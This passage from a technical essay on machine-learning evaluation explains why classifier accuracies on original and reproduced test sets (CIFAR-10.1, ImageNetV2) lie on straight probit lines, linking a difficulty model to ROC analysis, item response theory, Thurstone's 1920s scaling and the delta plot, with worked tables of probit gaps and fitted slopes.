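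A good straight line on probit axes is therefore weak evidence that difficulty is normally distributed.

### The same condition in signal detection

Psychologists reached this conclusion decades earlier, in work on how well people detect faint signals. An observer watches for a flash of light on many trials, only some of which contain one. In signal detection theory, each trial gives the observer some strength of evidence, and the observer reports a flash when the evidence exceeds a criterion. The hit rate is the share of flashes that the observer reports, and the false alarm rate is the share of empty trials on which the observer reports a flash. Lowering the criterion raises both rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the criterion varies.

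Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, write the ROC curve as R(p) = 1 − F₁(F₀⁻¹(1 − p)), where p is the false alarm rate, F₀ is the distribution of evidence on empty trials and F₁ is its distribution on trials with a signal. This is the formula for new accuracy in terms of original accuracy, written with error rates. The original test set corresponds to the empty trials, the new test set to the signal trials, and a classifier's skill to the criterion, so the original error rate corresponds to the false alarm rate and the new error rate to the hit rate.

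When both distributions of evidence are normal, the ROC curve is called binormal and is a straight line on probit axes. Its slope is the standard deviation for empty trials divided by that for signal trials, which corresponds to u. Its offset corresponds to −v, because the probit of an error rate is minus the probit of the accuracy. The area under an ROC curve is the probability that a random draw from the signal distribution exceeds one from the empty-trial distribution, and for a binormal curve it equals Φ(−v/√(1 + u²)). For test sets, this area is the probability that a random new image has a higher difficulty plus noise than a random original one, which is 65% in the invented example.

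According to Swets (1986), *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, a straight binormal ROC requires only "any form of distribution that can be transformed monotonically to the normal distribution". This is because applying the same increasing transformation to both distributions leaves the ROC curve unchanged, a result Swets credits to Egan's 1975 work and to a 1961 paper he wrote with Tanner and Birdsall. He also collected ROC curves from experiments on vision, memory for words and smells, and pigeons pecking at coloured lights, and from practical fields such as medical imaging and weather forecasting. Straight lines fitted these curves well, and almost all had slopes between 0.5 and 1.5.

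In medical statistics, Hanley (1988) later argued in *The Robustness of the "Binormal" Assumptions Used in Fitting ROC Curves* that such a fit reveals very little about the distributions behind it. Even if the true distributions had another form, such as gamma, the binormal curve would differ too little from the true one to matter in practice, and random variation in the sampled cases would hide the difference. In *The Use of the 'Binormal' Model for Parametric ROC Analysis*, Hanley (1996) chose pairs of distributions regardless of whether they looked normal. He then transformed the scale of each pair so that one distribution became normal, and the other came out close to normal too. He concluded that an ROC curve does not come from one "true" pair of distributions.

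The choice of axes depends on the distribution a researcher assumes. *Transformation models for ROC analysis* (2022) derives both common versions of the ROC curve from one formula, in which a normal reference distribution gives the binormal curve and a logistic one gives the bilogistic curve. Similarly, if one rescaling makes difficulty plus noise logistic in both test sets, the line is straight on logit axes instead of probit axes. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) still describes two normal distributions, up to a transformation, as the typical assumption, but adds that another distribution may suit some fields better. Gneiting and Vogel found that beta curves, which also have two parameters, fitted their examples better than binormal curves.

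They also point out that a binormal curve bends the same way throughout only when the two standard deviations are equal. Otherwise it crosses the diagonal, as does the line for two test sets whenever u differs from 1. In the invented example, the line crosses at a probit of 3, or 99.87% accuracy. A classifier better than that would score higher on the new set, even though the new images are harder on average, because fewer of them are extremely hard. The crossing is too close to 100% to matter here, but a steeper slope or a smaller rise in difficulty would move it into the range of ordinary accuracies.

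In an ROC experiment, the points come from one observer or medical test whose criterion moves along a single scale of evidence, so they fall on one curve by construction. The comparison with classifiers is limited because different classifiers are different programs and may not rank images in the same order. The difficulty model assumes a common order, and this assumption is most of its explanation for why the points lie near a curve.

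A theoretical model can produce a nearly straight line on probit axes without assigning a difficulty to each image. *Accuracy on the Line* derives such a line from a model with two classes, each a normally distributed cloud of points, in which the shift moves the centres of the clouds and changes their width. The proof covers linear classifiers trained without knowledge of the direction of the shift. In simulations, nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests, which the proof does not cover, followed the same line.

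The relation between two accuracies sometimes stays curved even on probit axes. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) compares accuracy between subpopulations of a dataset and finds that the relation stays curved in datasets with spurious correlations but becomes straight in datasets without them. A spurious correlation links a class to a feature, such as a typical background, that appears in most images of the class but has nothing to do with the class itself. If each classifier has a single skill, the curve means that no rescaling makes both distributions normal. A single skill may also be the wrong description, since a classifier that relies on the background can improve on one group of images while getting worse on another.

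### Images that no classifier gets right

A normal distribution of difficulty has no upper limit, but the model assumes that a classifier with enough skill can solve any image. Accuracy therefore approaches 100% on both test sets as skill rises. Mislabeled images break the assumption that every image is solvable, because even a perfect classifier would be marked wrong on them. Images too blurred to show their subject also break it.

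If a share π of the new images is impossible in this sense and the rest follow the difficulty model, the new accuracy is (1 − π)·F₂(s), which cannot exceed 1 − π. The table uses the two invented test sets from before, but with 3% of the new images impossible and an added classifier E with a skill of 4.5.

| Classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy, none impossible | New accuracy, 3% impossible | New probit, none impossible | New probit, 3% impossible |
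|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50.0% | 27.4% | 26.6% | −0.60 | −0.62 |
| B | 84.1% | 72.6% | 70.4% | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| C | 97.7% | 96.4% | 93.5% | 1.80 | 1.52 |
| E | 99.87% | 99.87% | 96.9% | 3.00 | 1.86 |

The impossible images lower the better classifiers' accuracy by at most 3 points. On the probit axis, they lower A by only 0.02 but E by more than 1.1. The slope was 1.2 throughout without these images, but with them it is 1.16 between A and B, 0.98 between B and C, and 0.35 between C and E. Beyond E the curve is almost flat, because the new probit cannot exceed probit(97%) = 1.88.

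The direction of the bend depends on which test sets contain the impossible images. If 3% of the images in both sets are impossible, the original accuracies fall too, and the curve gets steeper from A to E instead of flatter, with slopes of 1.24, 1.35 and 1.46. A reproduced test set with the same rate of labelling errors as the original would therefore bend the line upwards near the ceiling.

If the new test set differed from the original only in having a share π of impossible images, the new error rate would be π + (1 − π) × the original error rate. The high-threshold model in signal detection has the same formula. It assumes that a fixed share of signals passes a threshold that noise alone never reaches, and that the observer detects those signals whatever the criterion. Swets shows that this formula gives a distinctly curved line on probit axes, and he saw no sign of such curves in the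 data he collected. Impossible images alone would not fit the classifier results either, because the drop in accuracy would be π times the original accuracy. The best classifiers would then lose the most points, but on CIFAR-10 they lost the fewest.

Real test sets may still contain a few images that no classifier can get right. In their 2018 study, Recht and colleagues found images in the new CIFAR-10 set that all 30 of their classifiers got wrong. They also looked through the images that most classifiers missed and found that people could recognise all of them. Such images may just be very hard, and a better classifier may get them right later. The share of impossible images cannot exceed the best classifier's error rate, which was 4.5% on CIFAR-10.1 and 27.8% on ImageNetV2.

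On ImageNetV2 this limit is too loose to be useful. At those classifiers' accuracies, a few percent of impossible images would lower all the probits by similar small amounts, and the fitted offset would absorb most of the effect. A bend would be easier to see on CIFAR-10, where accuracies are higher. The best classifier there lies slightly above the logit line of Andreassen and colleagues, so there is no sign of flattening, but the confidence interval for its new accuracy, 94.5% to 96.4%, is too wide to rule out a small share of impossible images.

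## What a uniform rise in difficulty predicts for the two reproduced test sets

The simplest shift that the difficulty model allows is one in which the new images are harder on average but vary in difficulty as much as the old ones. This is a uniform rise in difficulty. If σ₁ and σ₂ both equal σ, the probit slope u is 1, and the line from the previous section becomes

z₂ = z₁ − δ, with δ = (μ₂ − μ₁)/√(σ² + 1).

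The probit gap δ does not depend on a classifier's skill, so every classifier loses the same amount on the probit scale. A single value of δ should then fit all 34 CIFAR-10 results, and another value should fit all 67 ImageNet results.

### The probit gap, model by model

PNASNet scored 82.9% on the original ImageNet images, a probit of 0.95, and 72.2% on the new ones, a probit of 0.59, so its gap is 0.36. The table repeats this calculation for other models. Recht and colleagues published the accuracies, rounded to a tenth of a point. The gaps and the probit lines fitted later in this section are new calculations from those figures. The last column shows the new accuracy each model would have if its gap were exactly 0.48 on CIFAR-10 or 0.35 on ImageNet, which are close to the average gaps.

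| Benchmark and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Raw drop | Probit gap | New accuracy at a constant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 0.45 | 95.2 |
| CIFAR-10: DARC | 96.6 | 89.5 | 7.1 | 0.57 | 91.1 |
| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet 28-10 | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 | 0.47 | 89.6 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110, pre-activation version | 93.4 | 86.5 | 6.9 | 0.40 | 84.8 |
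| CIFAR-10: random features, 32k | 83.3 | 67.9 | 15.4 | 0.50 | 68.7 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 0.36 | 72.6 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 0.34 | 66.7 |
| ImageNet: VGG-19 with batch normalization | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 0.35 | 61.8 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 0.31 | 42.6 |
| ImageNet: Fisher vectors, 256 centres | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 | 0.32 | 23.2 |
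| ImageNet: Fisher vectors, 16 centres | 21.2 | 15.0 | 6.2 | 0.24 | 12.5 |

On CIFAR-10 the drop in accuracy varies by a factor of five across models, but the best and weakest models have nearly the same probit gap. All 34 gaps lie between 0.40 and 0.57, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Sampling error from the 2,000 new images shifts a model's probit by 0.03 to 0.05, so much of this scatter could be chance. The models with the largest and smallest gaps, DARC and the pre-activation ResNet-110, have accuracies well inside the range, so the scatter does not follow accuracy.

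The mix of classes changes the gap slightly. Ships make up 8% of the images in CIFAR-10.1 and 10% of those in the original test set, so Recht and colleagues also built a version with exactly 200 images per class. On that version, the weakest model's gap is 0.48 instead of 0.50, and the best model's gap is still 0.45.

The gaps are even more similar for the 61 ImageNet models with original accuracies of 69% or more. They run from 0.32 to 0.37 with a standard deviation of 0.010, which is less than the sampling error of about 0.013 for one model on 10,000 images. The gaps can vary by less than the sampling error because all the models are tested on the same images, so an unusually hard sample lowers all their scores together.

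The prediction of a constant gap fails for the weakest ImageNet models. AlexNet and the two SqueezeNets have gaps of 0.31 to 0.33, and the weakest Fisher-vector model has a gap of only 0.24. That model's accuracy on the new test set is 2.5 percentage points higher than a constant gap implies, about seven times the sampling error.

If the gap δ is constant, the raw drop in accuracy is the area under the normal curve between z₁ − δ and z₁, which is largest when the interval is centred on zero, at z₁ = δ/2. For ImageNet, this predicts a maximum drop of 13.9 points at an original accuracy of 57%. The three networks near that accuracy lost 12.5 to 13.1 points, and the largest measured drop was 13.6 points, for the MobileNet at 71.0%. As predicted, the measured drop grows and then shrinks as original accuracy rises, but it peaks at a higher accuracy than a uniform rise in difficulty implies.

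### Why the raw slopes exceed 1

A straight probit line is a curve on raw axes, and its slope there depends on the accuracy. Write φ for the normal density, the height of the bell curve. If the original accuracy rises by a small amount ε, its probit z₁ rises by ε/φ(z₁), because Φ has slope φ. The new probit z₂ then rises by u times as much, and the new accuracy by φ(z₂) times that. Dividing by ε gives

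local raw slope = u·φ(z₂)/φ(z₁).

For a uniform rise, u is 1 and z₂ is z₁ − δ. The density φ(z) is proportional to e^(−z²/2), so the ratio simplifies to

local raw slope = e^(δ(z₁ − δ/2)).

The slope is greater than 1 when z₁ exceeds δ/2, which corresponds to original accuracies above 57% for the ImageNet gap and 59% for the CIFAR-10 gap. Below those accuracies, the slope is less than 1.

| Original accuracy | Raw slope at a gap of 0.35 (ImageNet) | Raw slope at a gap of 0.48 (CIFAR-10) |
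|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 60% | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| 70% | 1.13 | 1.15 |
| 80% | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| 90% | 1.47 | 1.65 |
| 95% | 1.67 | 1.96 |
| 98% | 1.93 | 2.39 |

We can check these values against the published raw lines by giving every model on a benchmark the same gap and fitting a straight line to the resulting accuracies. The predicted slope is about 1.75 for the 34 CIFAR-10 models, compared with a measured 1.69, and about 1.15 for the 64 convolutional networks on ImageNet, compared with a measured 1.11. Both predictions lie within the 95% intervals of the measured slopes.

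A uniform rise in difficulty also explains most of the difference in raw slope between the benchmarks. CIFAR-10's raw line is steeper mainly because its models are more accurate, and the curve is steeper near 100%. Even with the smaller ImageNet gap, a group of models at 95% accuracy would have a raw slope of 1.67.

Recht and colleagues interpret the slopes differently. Since models with higher original accuracy lose fewer points, they write that "model robustness improves with increasing accuracy", though less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. This is correct if robustness means a small drop in percentage points, but other measures give different results. The best CIFAR-10 model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 4.5%, a factor of 2.8, while the weakest model's rose from 16.7% to 32.1%, a factor of 1.9. The best model is therefore less robust by the ratio of error rates, and the two are about equally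 robust by the probit gap.

The difficulty model gives a reason to prefer the probit gap, because under that model a more accurate classifier is no more robust to the change in the images. When a test set gets harder, a classifier mostly loses the images that it only just got right before. A classifier at 98% accuracy loses fewer percentage points because it has few images this close to the limit of its skill.

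Andreassen and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring effective robustness, which they define as a model's accuracy on the new test set minus the new accuracy that the fitted line gives for its original accuracy. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, whether it scores 60% or 98%. If difficulty rises uniformly, a model is effectively robust only if its probit gap is smaller than the other models'.

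The same point changes the argument that test-set reuse did not cause overfitting, which compared the measured slopes with 1. If the new images are uniformly harder and nobody has overfitted, the CIFAR-10 slope should be about 1.75. Moderate overfitting among the best models could lower it to 1.4, which is still well above 1, so a comparison with 1 could miss the overfitting. The measured slope is close to 1.75, so the argument still holds under this stricter comparison, as long as the rise in difficulty was uniform.

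### What a fitted slope below 1 means

Fitting u instead of fixing it at 1 lets us test whether the spread of difficulty changed. A classifier's gap on the probit scale is then (1 − u)z₁ − v, which grows with accuracy when u is below 1. In the difficulty model, u is the ratio of the total spread in the original set, √(σ₁² + 1), to that in the new set, so a slope below 1 means that difficulty varies more in the new set. A wider spread lengthens the tail of very hard images, where strong classifiers make most of their errors, so their gap is larger than that of weak ones.

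The table lists fitted lines on three scales. The probit lines are least-squares fits to the accuracies in the 2019 paper.

| Test sets and models | Scale | Slope | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, 34 models | raw (Recht and colleagues) | 1.69 | −72.7 |
| CIFAR-10.1, the same 34 models | probit | 0.96 | −0.41 |
| CIFAR-10.1, earlier models plus weak ones | logit (Andreassen and colleagues) | 0.83 | −0.47 |
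| ImageNetV2, 64 convolutional networks | raw (Recht and colleagues) | 1.11 | −20.2 |
| ImageNetV2, 61 strongest models | probit | 0.99 | −0.34 |
| ImageNetV2, the same 64 networks | probit | 0.97 | −0.33 |
| ImageNetV2, all 67 models | probit | 0.95 | −0.32 |
| ImageNetV2, all 67 plus weak ones | logit (Andreassen and colleagues) | 0.92 | −0.49 |

The 95% interval for the probit slope runs from about 0.92 to just above 1 for the CIFAR-10 models, and from about 0.96 to 1.01 for the 61 strongest ImageNet models. These intervals treat the models as independent, which they are not, so the real uncertainty is larger. Both intervals include 1, so neither result shows that the spread of difficulty changed.

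With all 67 ImageNet models, the slope is 0.95 and its interval no longer includes 1. Taken literally, this means the variance of difficulty plus noise is about 10% larger in the new set. However, this conclusion depends on AlexNet, the SqueezeNets and especially the three Fisher-vector models, which use hand-designed features and may not rank images by difficulty as a neural network does.

The difficulty model also does not account for lucky guesses. A random guesser scores 10% on both CIFAR-10 test sets, so its gap is zero, while a constant gap of 0.48 would put its accuracy on the new set at 4%. Any collection with very weak CIFAR-10 models will therefore give a slope below 1, whatever happened to the spread of difficulty. This probably explains part of the low CIFAR-10 slope that Andreassen and colleagues found.

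The published slopes are below 1 partly because they use the logit scale, which stretches high accuracies more than the probit scale does. A constant probit gap therefore produces a logit slope below 1. Between the weakest and the best of the 34 CIFAR-10 models, a gap of 0.48 corresponds to a logit slope of 0.88. Between AlexNet and PNASNet, a gap of 0.35 corresponds to a logit slope of 0.97. We should compare the published logit slopes of 0.83 and 0.92 with these values, not with 1.

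Whether a rise in difficulty counts as uniform depends partly on the choice of scale. If difficulty plus noise were logistic instead of normal, a uniform rise would give a slope of 1 on logit axes, and the CIFAR-10 slope of 0.83 would mean that the spread had grown by about a fifth. The probit and logit scales fit the data about equally well, so the fits are not enough to choose between them. The choice matters less for ImageNet, because most models' accuracies on it are far from 100%.

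Test-set reuse could also lower the slope if it inflated the best models' original scores more than the others', which would widen the best models' gaps. With the CIFAR-10 slope of 0.96, the best model's gap is about 0.05 probit units larger than the weakest model's. If reuse caused all of that difference, it would have raised the best model's original accuracy by only about 0.2 points, from 98.2% to 98.4%.

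### Top-5 accuracy

The top-5 results for ImageNet do not fit a constant probit gap between the original and reproduced test sets. The gap is 0.28 for the weakest Fisher-vector model, 0.36 for AlexNet (79.1% to 67.4%), 0.44 for a ResNet-50 (92.9% to 84.7%) and 0.49 for PNASNet (96.2% to 90.1%). The slope between AlexNet and PNASNet on probit axes is 0.87.

An image's exact label can be hard to predict but easy to include among five guesses. Top-5 accuracy therefore has its own distribution of difficulty, and its spread can change even if the top-1 spread does not. A slope of 0.87 would mean that the total variance is about a third larger in the new set.

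Another possible explanation is that the new test set contains more images that no classifier can get right, which would lower accuracy most for models near 100%. If every model had AlexNet's top-5 gap of 0.36, PNASNet would score 92.1% on the new images. If the share of impossible images were also about 2 percentage points higher than in the original set, its accuracy would fall to the measured 90.1%. The same increase would lower a top-1 accuracy of 72% by only about 1.5 points, so it would be hard to see in the main results.

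### Two theories of the probit slope

The slope has a different meaning in the two-class model of *Accuracy on the Line*. There the shift multiplies the distance between the two class centres by α and the width of each class by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier, the probit slope is close to α/γ, so it falls below 1 if the classes move closer together or spread out. The offset is close to zero when the data have many dimensions, because a random direction is then nearly perpendicular to the classifier's weight vector.

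A uniform rise in difficulty produces the opposite pattern, a slope of 1 and a negative offset. The measured lines, with slopes of 0.95 to 0.99 and offsets of −0.3 to −0.4, look much more like this pattern. The comparison is not quite fair, because 50% is chance in a two-class problem, so a zero offset there only means that random guessing is equally accurate on both test sets. With 1,000 classes, a model at 50% is far above chance, and its accuracy has plenty of room to fall.

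### Models after 2019

The best ImageNet model in these tables dates from 2018. In 2021, Andreassen and colleagues tracked much larger networks, pre-trained on Google's internal JFT image collection, as they were fine-tuned on ImageNet. Partway through, the networks rose above the trend, so their gaps were smaller than usual, but by the end they were back on it. *Accuracy on the Line* likewise found that networks pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 follow the same line on CIFAR-10.2 as networks trained from scratch.

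Models above 90% on ImageNet would give a sharper test because the candidate lines diverge there. At an original accuracy of 91%, the raw line of 2019 predicts 80.8% on ImageNetV2, a constant probit gap of 0.35 predicts 83.9%, and the probit line fitted to all 67 models predicts 83.2%. A test set of 10,000 images is large enough to distinguish the raw line from the other two, but not a uniform rise in difficulty from a slightly wider spread.

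### What u and v leave undetermined

Even a perfectly measured line would not give the mean and spread of difficulty. The model has four of these numbers, μ₁, σ₁, μ₂ and σ₂, and the line provides only two, u and v. Setting μ₁ to zero costs nothing, because adding a constant to every difficulty and every skill changes no accuracy. That still leaves three unknowns. For any choice of σ₁ (provided that it does not make σ₂² negative), the other two follow from the formulas for u and v:

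σ₂² + 1 = (σ₁² + 1)/u² and μ₂ = −v·√(σ₂² + 1).

The table applies these formulas to the line for all 67 ImageNet models, with u = 0.95 and v = −0.32. The accuracies on each test set are exactly the same in every row.

| Original spread σ₁ | New spread σ₂ | Rise in mean difficulty | PNASNet's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.47 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 1.05 | 3.00 |

In the top row, all the original images are equally difficult, and each classifier's errors on them are pure noise. In the bottom row, difficulty accounts for 90% of the variance, so classifiers make largely the same mistakes. Only the overlap between the classifiers' errors distinguishes these cases.

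The line determines how large the rise is relative to the total spread of difficulty and noise. For a uniform rise, this is the probit gap δ, about 0.35 standard deviations on ImageNet and 0.48 on CIFAR-10. The line also determines the probability that a random new image is harder than a random old one, counting both difficulty and noise. For a uniform rise, this probability is Φ(δ/√2), which is 60% for ImageNetV2 and 63% for CIFAR-10.1, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The small shift on ImageNetV2 is enough to lower a typical network's accuracy by 12 points.

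## The same model in item response theory

We can separate difficulty from noise using records of which classifier got which image right, but not using the probit line alone. Item response theory (IRT) is the branch of statistics that deals with such records. Its data are usually test results in a table, with a row for each test-taker, a column for each question, and a 1 or 0 in each cell for a right or wrong answer. IRT uses this table to estimate an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each question. With classifiers as the test-takers and images as the questions, the difficulty model is one of the earliest IRT models.

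### Item characteristic curves

In IRT, an item characteristic curve gives the probability of a correct answer to one question, called an item, as a function of the test-taker's ability s. The difficulty model's response curve gives the probability that one classifier is correct as a function of the image's difficulty τ. Both curves plot Φ(s − τ), which rises with s for fixed τ and falls with τ for fixed s. IRT texts usually write θ for ability and b for difficulty, but the formulas here keep s and τ.

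| Model | Probability of a correct answer | Numbers per question |
|---|---|---|
| One-parameter normal ogive | Φ(s − τ) | τ |
| Two-parameter normal ogive | Φ(a(s − τ)) | τ, a |
| Rasch, or one-parameter logistic (1PL) | 1/(1 + e^(−(s − τ))) | τ |
| Two-parameter logistic (2PL) | 1/(1 + e^(−a(s − τ))) | τ, a |
| Three-parameter logistic (3PL) | c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^(−a(s − τ))) | τ, a, c |

"Ogive" is an old word for an S-shaped cumulative curve. The difficulty τ sets the position of the curve, and the discrimination a sets its steepness. A question with high discrimination separates test-takers just below its difficulty from those just above it. The guessing parameter c is the chance that a test-taker with very low ability answers correctly, such as 0.25 on a question with four options. With τ = 3, a = 2 and c = 0.1, the 3PL model gives a 21% chance of a correct answer at ability 2, 55% at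 ability 3 and 89% at ability 4.

Psychometricians were using the normal ogive in the 1940s. Georg Rasch published his logistic model in 1960, and *Item Response Theory* (2021) dates the two- and three-parameter versions to 1968. The logistic formula is easier to work with, and the logistic function of 1.7x never differs from Φ(x) by more than 0.01.

Accuracy is the average of these probabilities over all the questions. IRT calls their sum the true score, which *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation* (Cardoso, Santos and colleagues, 2025) uses to summarise a classifier's performance. The model of Recht and colleagues is the one-parameter normal ogive averaged over questions whose difficulties follow a normal distribution, which gives their accuracy formula, Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)). IRT can compute the average without assuming a normal distribution, because it can estimate each question's difficulty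 separately.

### Absolute scaling in the 1920s

The straight line on probit axes is older than item response theory. In *A Method of Scaling Psychological and Educational Tests* (1925), the psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to place schoolchildren of different ages on one scale. He used Burt's results from 3,000 London children on the Binet intelligence questions.

Thurstone assumed that ability is normally distributed within each age group. Each question has a position S on the same scale, and children above S answer it correctly. If an age group has mean M and standard deviation σ, the question lies X = (S − M)/σ standard deviations above the group's mean. X is the probit of the share of the group that fails the question. For example, 39.1% of seven-year-olds answered question 40 correctly, so X is 0.28 for them. For eight-year-olds, the share was 68.2%, so X is −0.47.

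The question's position S does not depend on who answers it, so for two age groups

M₁ + X₁σ₁ = M₂ + X₂σ₂, which gives X₂ = (σ₁/σ₂)X₁ + (M₁ − M₂)/σ₂.

This is the line for two test sets, with σ₁ and σ₂ as the total spreads. Thurstone's rule has no noise, but noise with the same variance for every question would only widen the spreads. The roles of the people and the questions are swapped:

| In the classifier plots | In Thurstone's plots |
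|---|---|
| Each point is a classifier | Each point is a question |
| Skill of the classifier | Difficulty of the question |
| Difficulty of an image | Ability of a child |
| Original and new test sets | Younger and older age groups |
| Share of images the classifier gets right | Share of children who fail the question |

The line fitted well. For every pair of adjacent age groups, the correlation between the two sets of X values was above 0.97.

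Two years later, in *The Unit of Measurement in Education Scales*, Thurstone applied the method to Trabue's sentence-completion test, which children from Grade II to Grade XII had taken. For Grades VII and VIII, he had 36 sentences and obtained the line X₈ = 0.920·X₇ − 0.317. Grade VIII had a higher mean than Grade VII by about a third of a standard deviation, and its spread was about 9% wider. By coincidence, the line is close to the probit line for all 67 ImageNet models, which has a slope of 0.95 and an offset of −0.32.

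Thurstone was criticizing an older method by Thorndike, which corrected for the difference in means between grades but assumed that every grade has the same spread. That assumption is equivalent to a uniform rise in difficulty. A slope of 0.92 is close to 1, but ten such steps from Grade II to Grade XII would multiply the spread by 2.3, and Thurstone found that it more than doubled. Because of this error, Trabue's difficulty values changed with the grade that supplied the answers, when they should have stayed the same. The value for Sentence 10 rose from 2.79 in Grade II to 6.83 in Grade XII. After Thurstone corrected for both mean and spread, it stayed near 3.8.

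Thurstone also wrote that if the plot is straight, both distributions "may be assumed to be normal on the same scale", and if it is distinctly bent, they cannot both be normal on one scale. This is the condition derived earlier for test sets, and he published it more than thirty years before the signal detection work that Swets cites.

Two details of Thurstone's procedure would change the classifier fits slightly. He took the slope from the ratio of the standard deviations of the two sets of X values, which treats both axes alike. A least-squares slope equals that ratio times the correlation, so with a correlation of 0.98 it is 2% lower, and scatter alone can explain part of why a slope falls slightly below 1. He also dropped every question that more than 90% or fewer than 10% of either grade answered correctly, because extreme proportions are unreliable on this scale. The same rule would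 remove most of the CIFAR-10 classifiers.

### The delta plot

Test designers later used the line to find questions that are unfairly hard for one group. William Angoff proposed the delta plot in the early 1970s, and Magis and Facon (2014), in *deltaPlotR*, describe the procedure. For each question and each group of test-takers, compute z, the probit of the share who answer wrongly, and convert it to a delta score:

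Δ = 4z + 13.

A question that half the group answers correctly has a delta of 13, and one that 84.1% answer correctly has a delta of 9. Each question is a point with one group's delta on each axis. If the two groups are comparable, the correlation between their deltas is typically 0.98 or 0.99. A difference in average ability moves the whole cloud of points off the diagonal but does not count as evidence of bias.

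The next step is to draw the main axis of the cloud and measure each question's perpendicular distance from it. Most studies flag a question whose distance exceeds 1.5 delta points. Such questions show differential item functioning, meaning they are harder for one group than that group's results on the other questions suggest. Magis and Facon recommend a threshold based on the scatter of the points, because the fixed one usually misses too many questions. At the usual 5% level, their threshold flags about one question in twenty even if all the scatter is due to chance.

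A classifier with high effective robustness corresponds to a flagged question, since it does better on the new test set than expected from its accuracy on the original one. The classifiers in the 2019 study would all pass the fixed test easily. The probit gaps of the 34 CIFAR-10 models range from 1.6 to 2.3 delta points, so none is far from the average.

A question can fall off the line even if it isn't biased. Angoff and Ford (1971), in *Item-Race Interaction on a Test of Scholastic Aptitude*, compared Black and White students in Georgia who took the 1970 PSAT, a college admissions practice test. The difference between the groups varied from question to question. This variation shrank when they matched students on their mathematics scores to compare them on the verbal questions, and on their verbal scores to compare them on the mathematics questions. They concluded that the overall difference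 in performance between the groups contributed to the variation.

Unequal discrimination would produce such an effect. Suppose that ability has a standard deviation of 1 in each of two groups and that their means differ by 1. Under the two-parameter normal ogive, a question with a discrimination of 0.5 shifts by 1.8 delta points between the groups, and one with a discrimination of 2 shifts by 3.6. The points then scatter around the line even if both questions are fair.

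A similar plot for the Rasch model compares estimated difficulties instead of proportions. Because the model gives every question the same discrimination, the difficulties estimated from two groups should differ only by a constant, so the line must have a slope of 1. In an example from *Identifying Item Bias* that compares boys and girls, most questions lie in a band along such a line, and a smaller band of questions that favour girls lies well below it. Classifiers could split in the same way, with a second group on a parallel line.

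### What each added parameter does to the probit line

The difficulty model uses only the difficulty parameter from IRT. Adding discrimination or guessing changes the accuracy formula, and we can work out how each affects the line.

**A discrimination shared by all.** If every classifier and image has the same discrimination a, then Φ(a(s − τ)) is the probability that τ plus noise with standard deviation 1/a falls below s. The accuracy is

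Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1/a²)),

and the probit line stays straight. Its slope becomes √(σ₁² + 1/a²)/√(σ₂² + 1/a²). The line is also straight if the two test sets have different discriminations, as long as each is the same for all the classifiers. In that case a slope other than 1 can come from a change in discrimination with no change in the spread of difficulty.

In the 2PL model each question, here an image, has its own discrimination. The classifiers still fall on one curve, because they all face the same mixture of images, but the curve can bend. Suppose half the images in each of the two invented test sets from earlier have a discrimination of 0.5 and the other half have 2. The probit slope is then 1.27 between classifiers A and B and 1.17 between B and C, and a straight line from A to C misses B by 1.4 points of accuracy. This bend comes from a fourfold difference in discrimination, so the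 bend from a moderate difference would be hard to see.

**Discrimination that varies by classifier.** Standard IRT does not let discrimination vary by test-taker. Classifier D in the earlier example in effect had a discrimination of 0.5, because its noise had a standard deviation of 2. Each value of the discrimination a produces its own line, as the table shows for the same two test sets.

| Classifier's discrimination | Slope | Offset | New accuracy if original is 50% | New accuracy if original is 84.1% | New accuracy if original is 97.7% |
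|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.07 | −0.35 | 36.3% | 76.5% | 96.4% |
| 1 | 1.20 | −0.60 | 27.4% | 72.6% | 96.4% |
| 2 | 1.36 | −0.83 | 20.3% | 70.1% | 97.0% |

If discriminations ranged from 0.5 to 2, the band of classifiers would be about 16 points wide at an original accuracy of 50%. The narrow lines on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 are therefore evidence that classifiers respond to difficulty about equally sharply. The evidence is weaker for the best classifiers, because the lines for different discriminations nearly meet at high accuracy.

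With a guessing floor c, accuracy becomes c + (1 − c)·Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)). A classifier with no skill then scores c on both test sets, so it lies on the diagonal. The table uses the same test sets with a floor of 10%, the expected accuracy of random guessing among ten classes.

| Skill | Original accuracy, no floor | New accuracy, no floor | Original accuracy, 10% floor | New accuracy, 10% floor | Probit slope to the next row, 10% floor |
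|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 2.3% | 0.1% | 12.0% | 10.1% | 0.3 |
| −1.5 | 15.9% | 3.6% | 24.3% | 13.2% | 0.9 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 27.4% | 55.0% | 34.7% | 1.1 |
| 1.5 | 84.1% | 72.6% | 85.7% | 75.3% | 1.2 |
| 3 | 97.7% | 96.4% | 98.0% | 96.8% | |

Without the floor, the slope is 1.2 everywhere. The floor flattens the line at the low end and leaves it almost unchanged above 50%. Impossible images instead flatten the line at the high end.

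Guessing probably does not explain the small probit gap of the weakest Fisher-vector model on ImageNet. That explanation would require a guessing floor of about 7% on both test sets, whereas random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.1%. A weak model might reach 7% by narrowing each image down to about 14 classes and guessing among them, but it seems unlikely to do this for every image.

### IRT models fitted to classifiers

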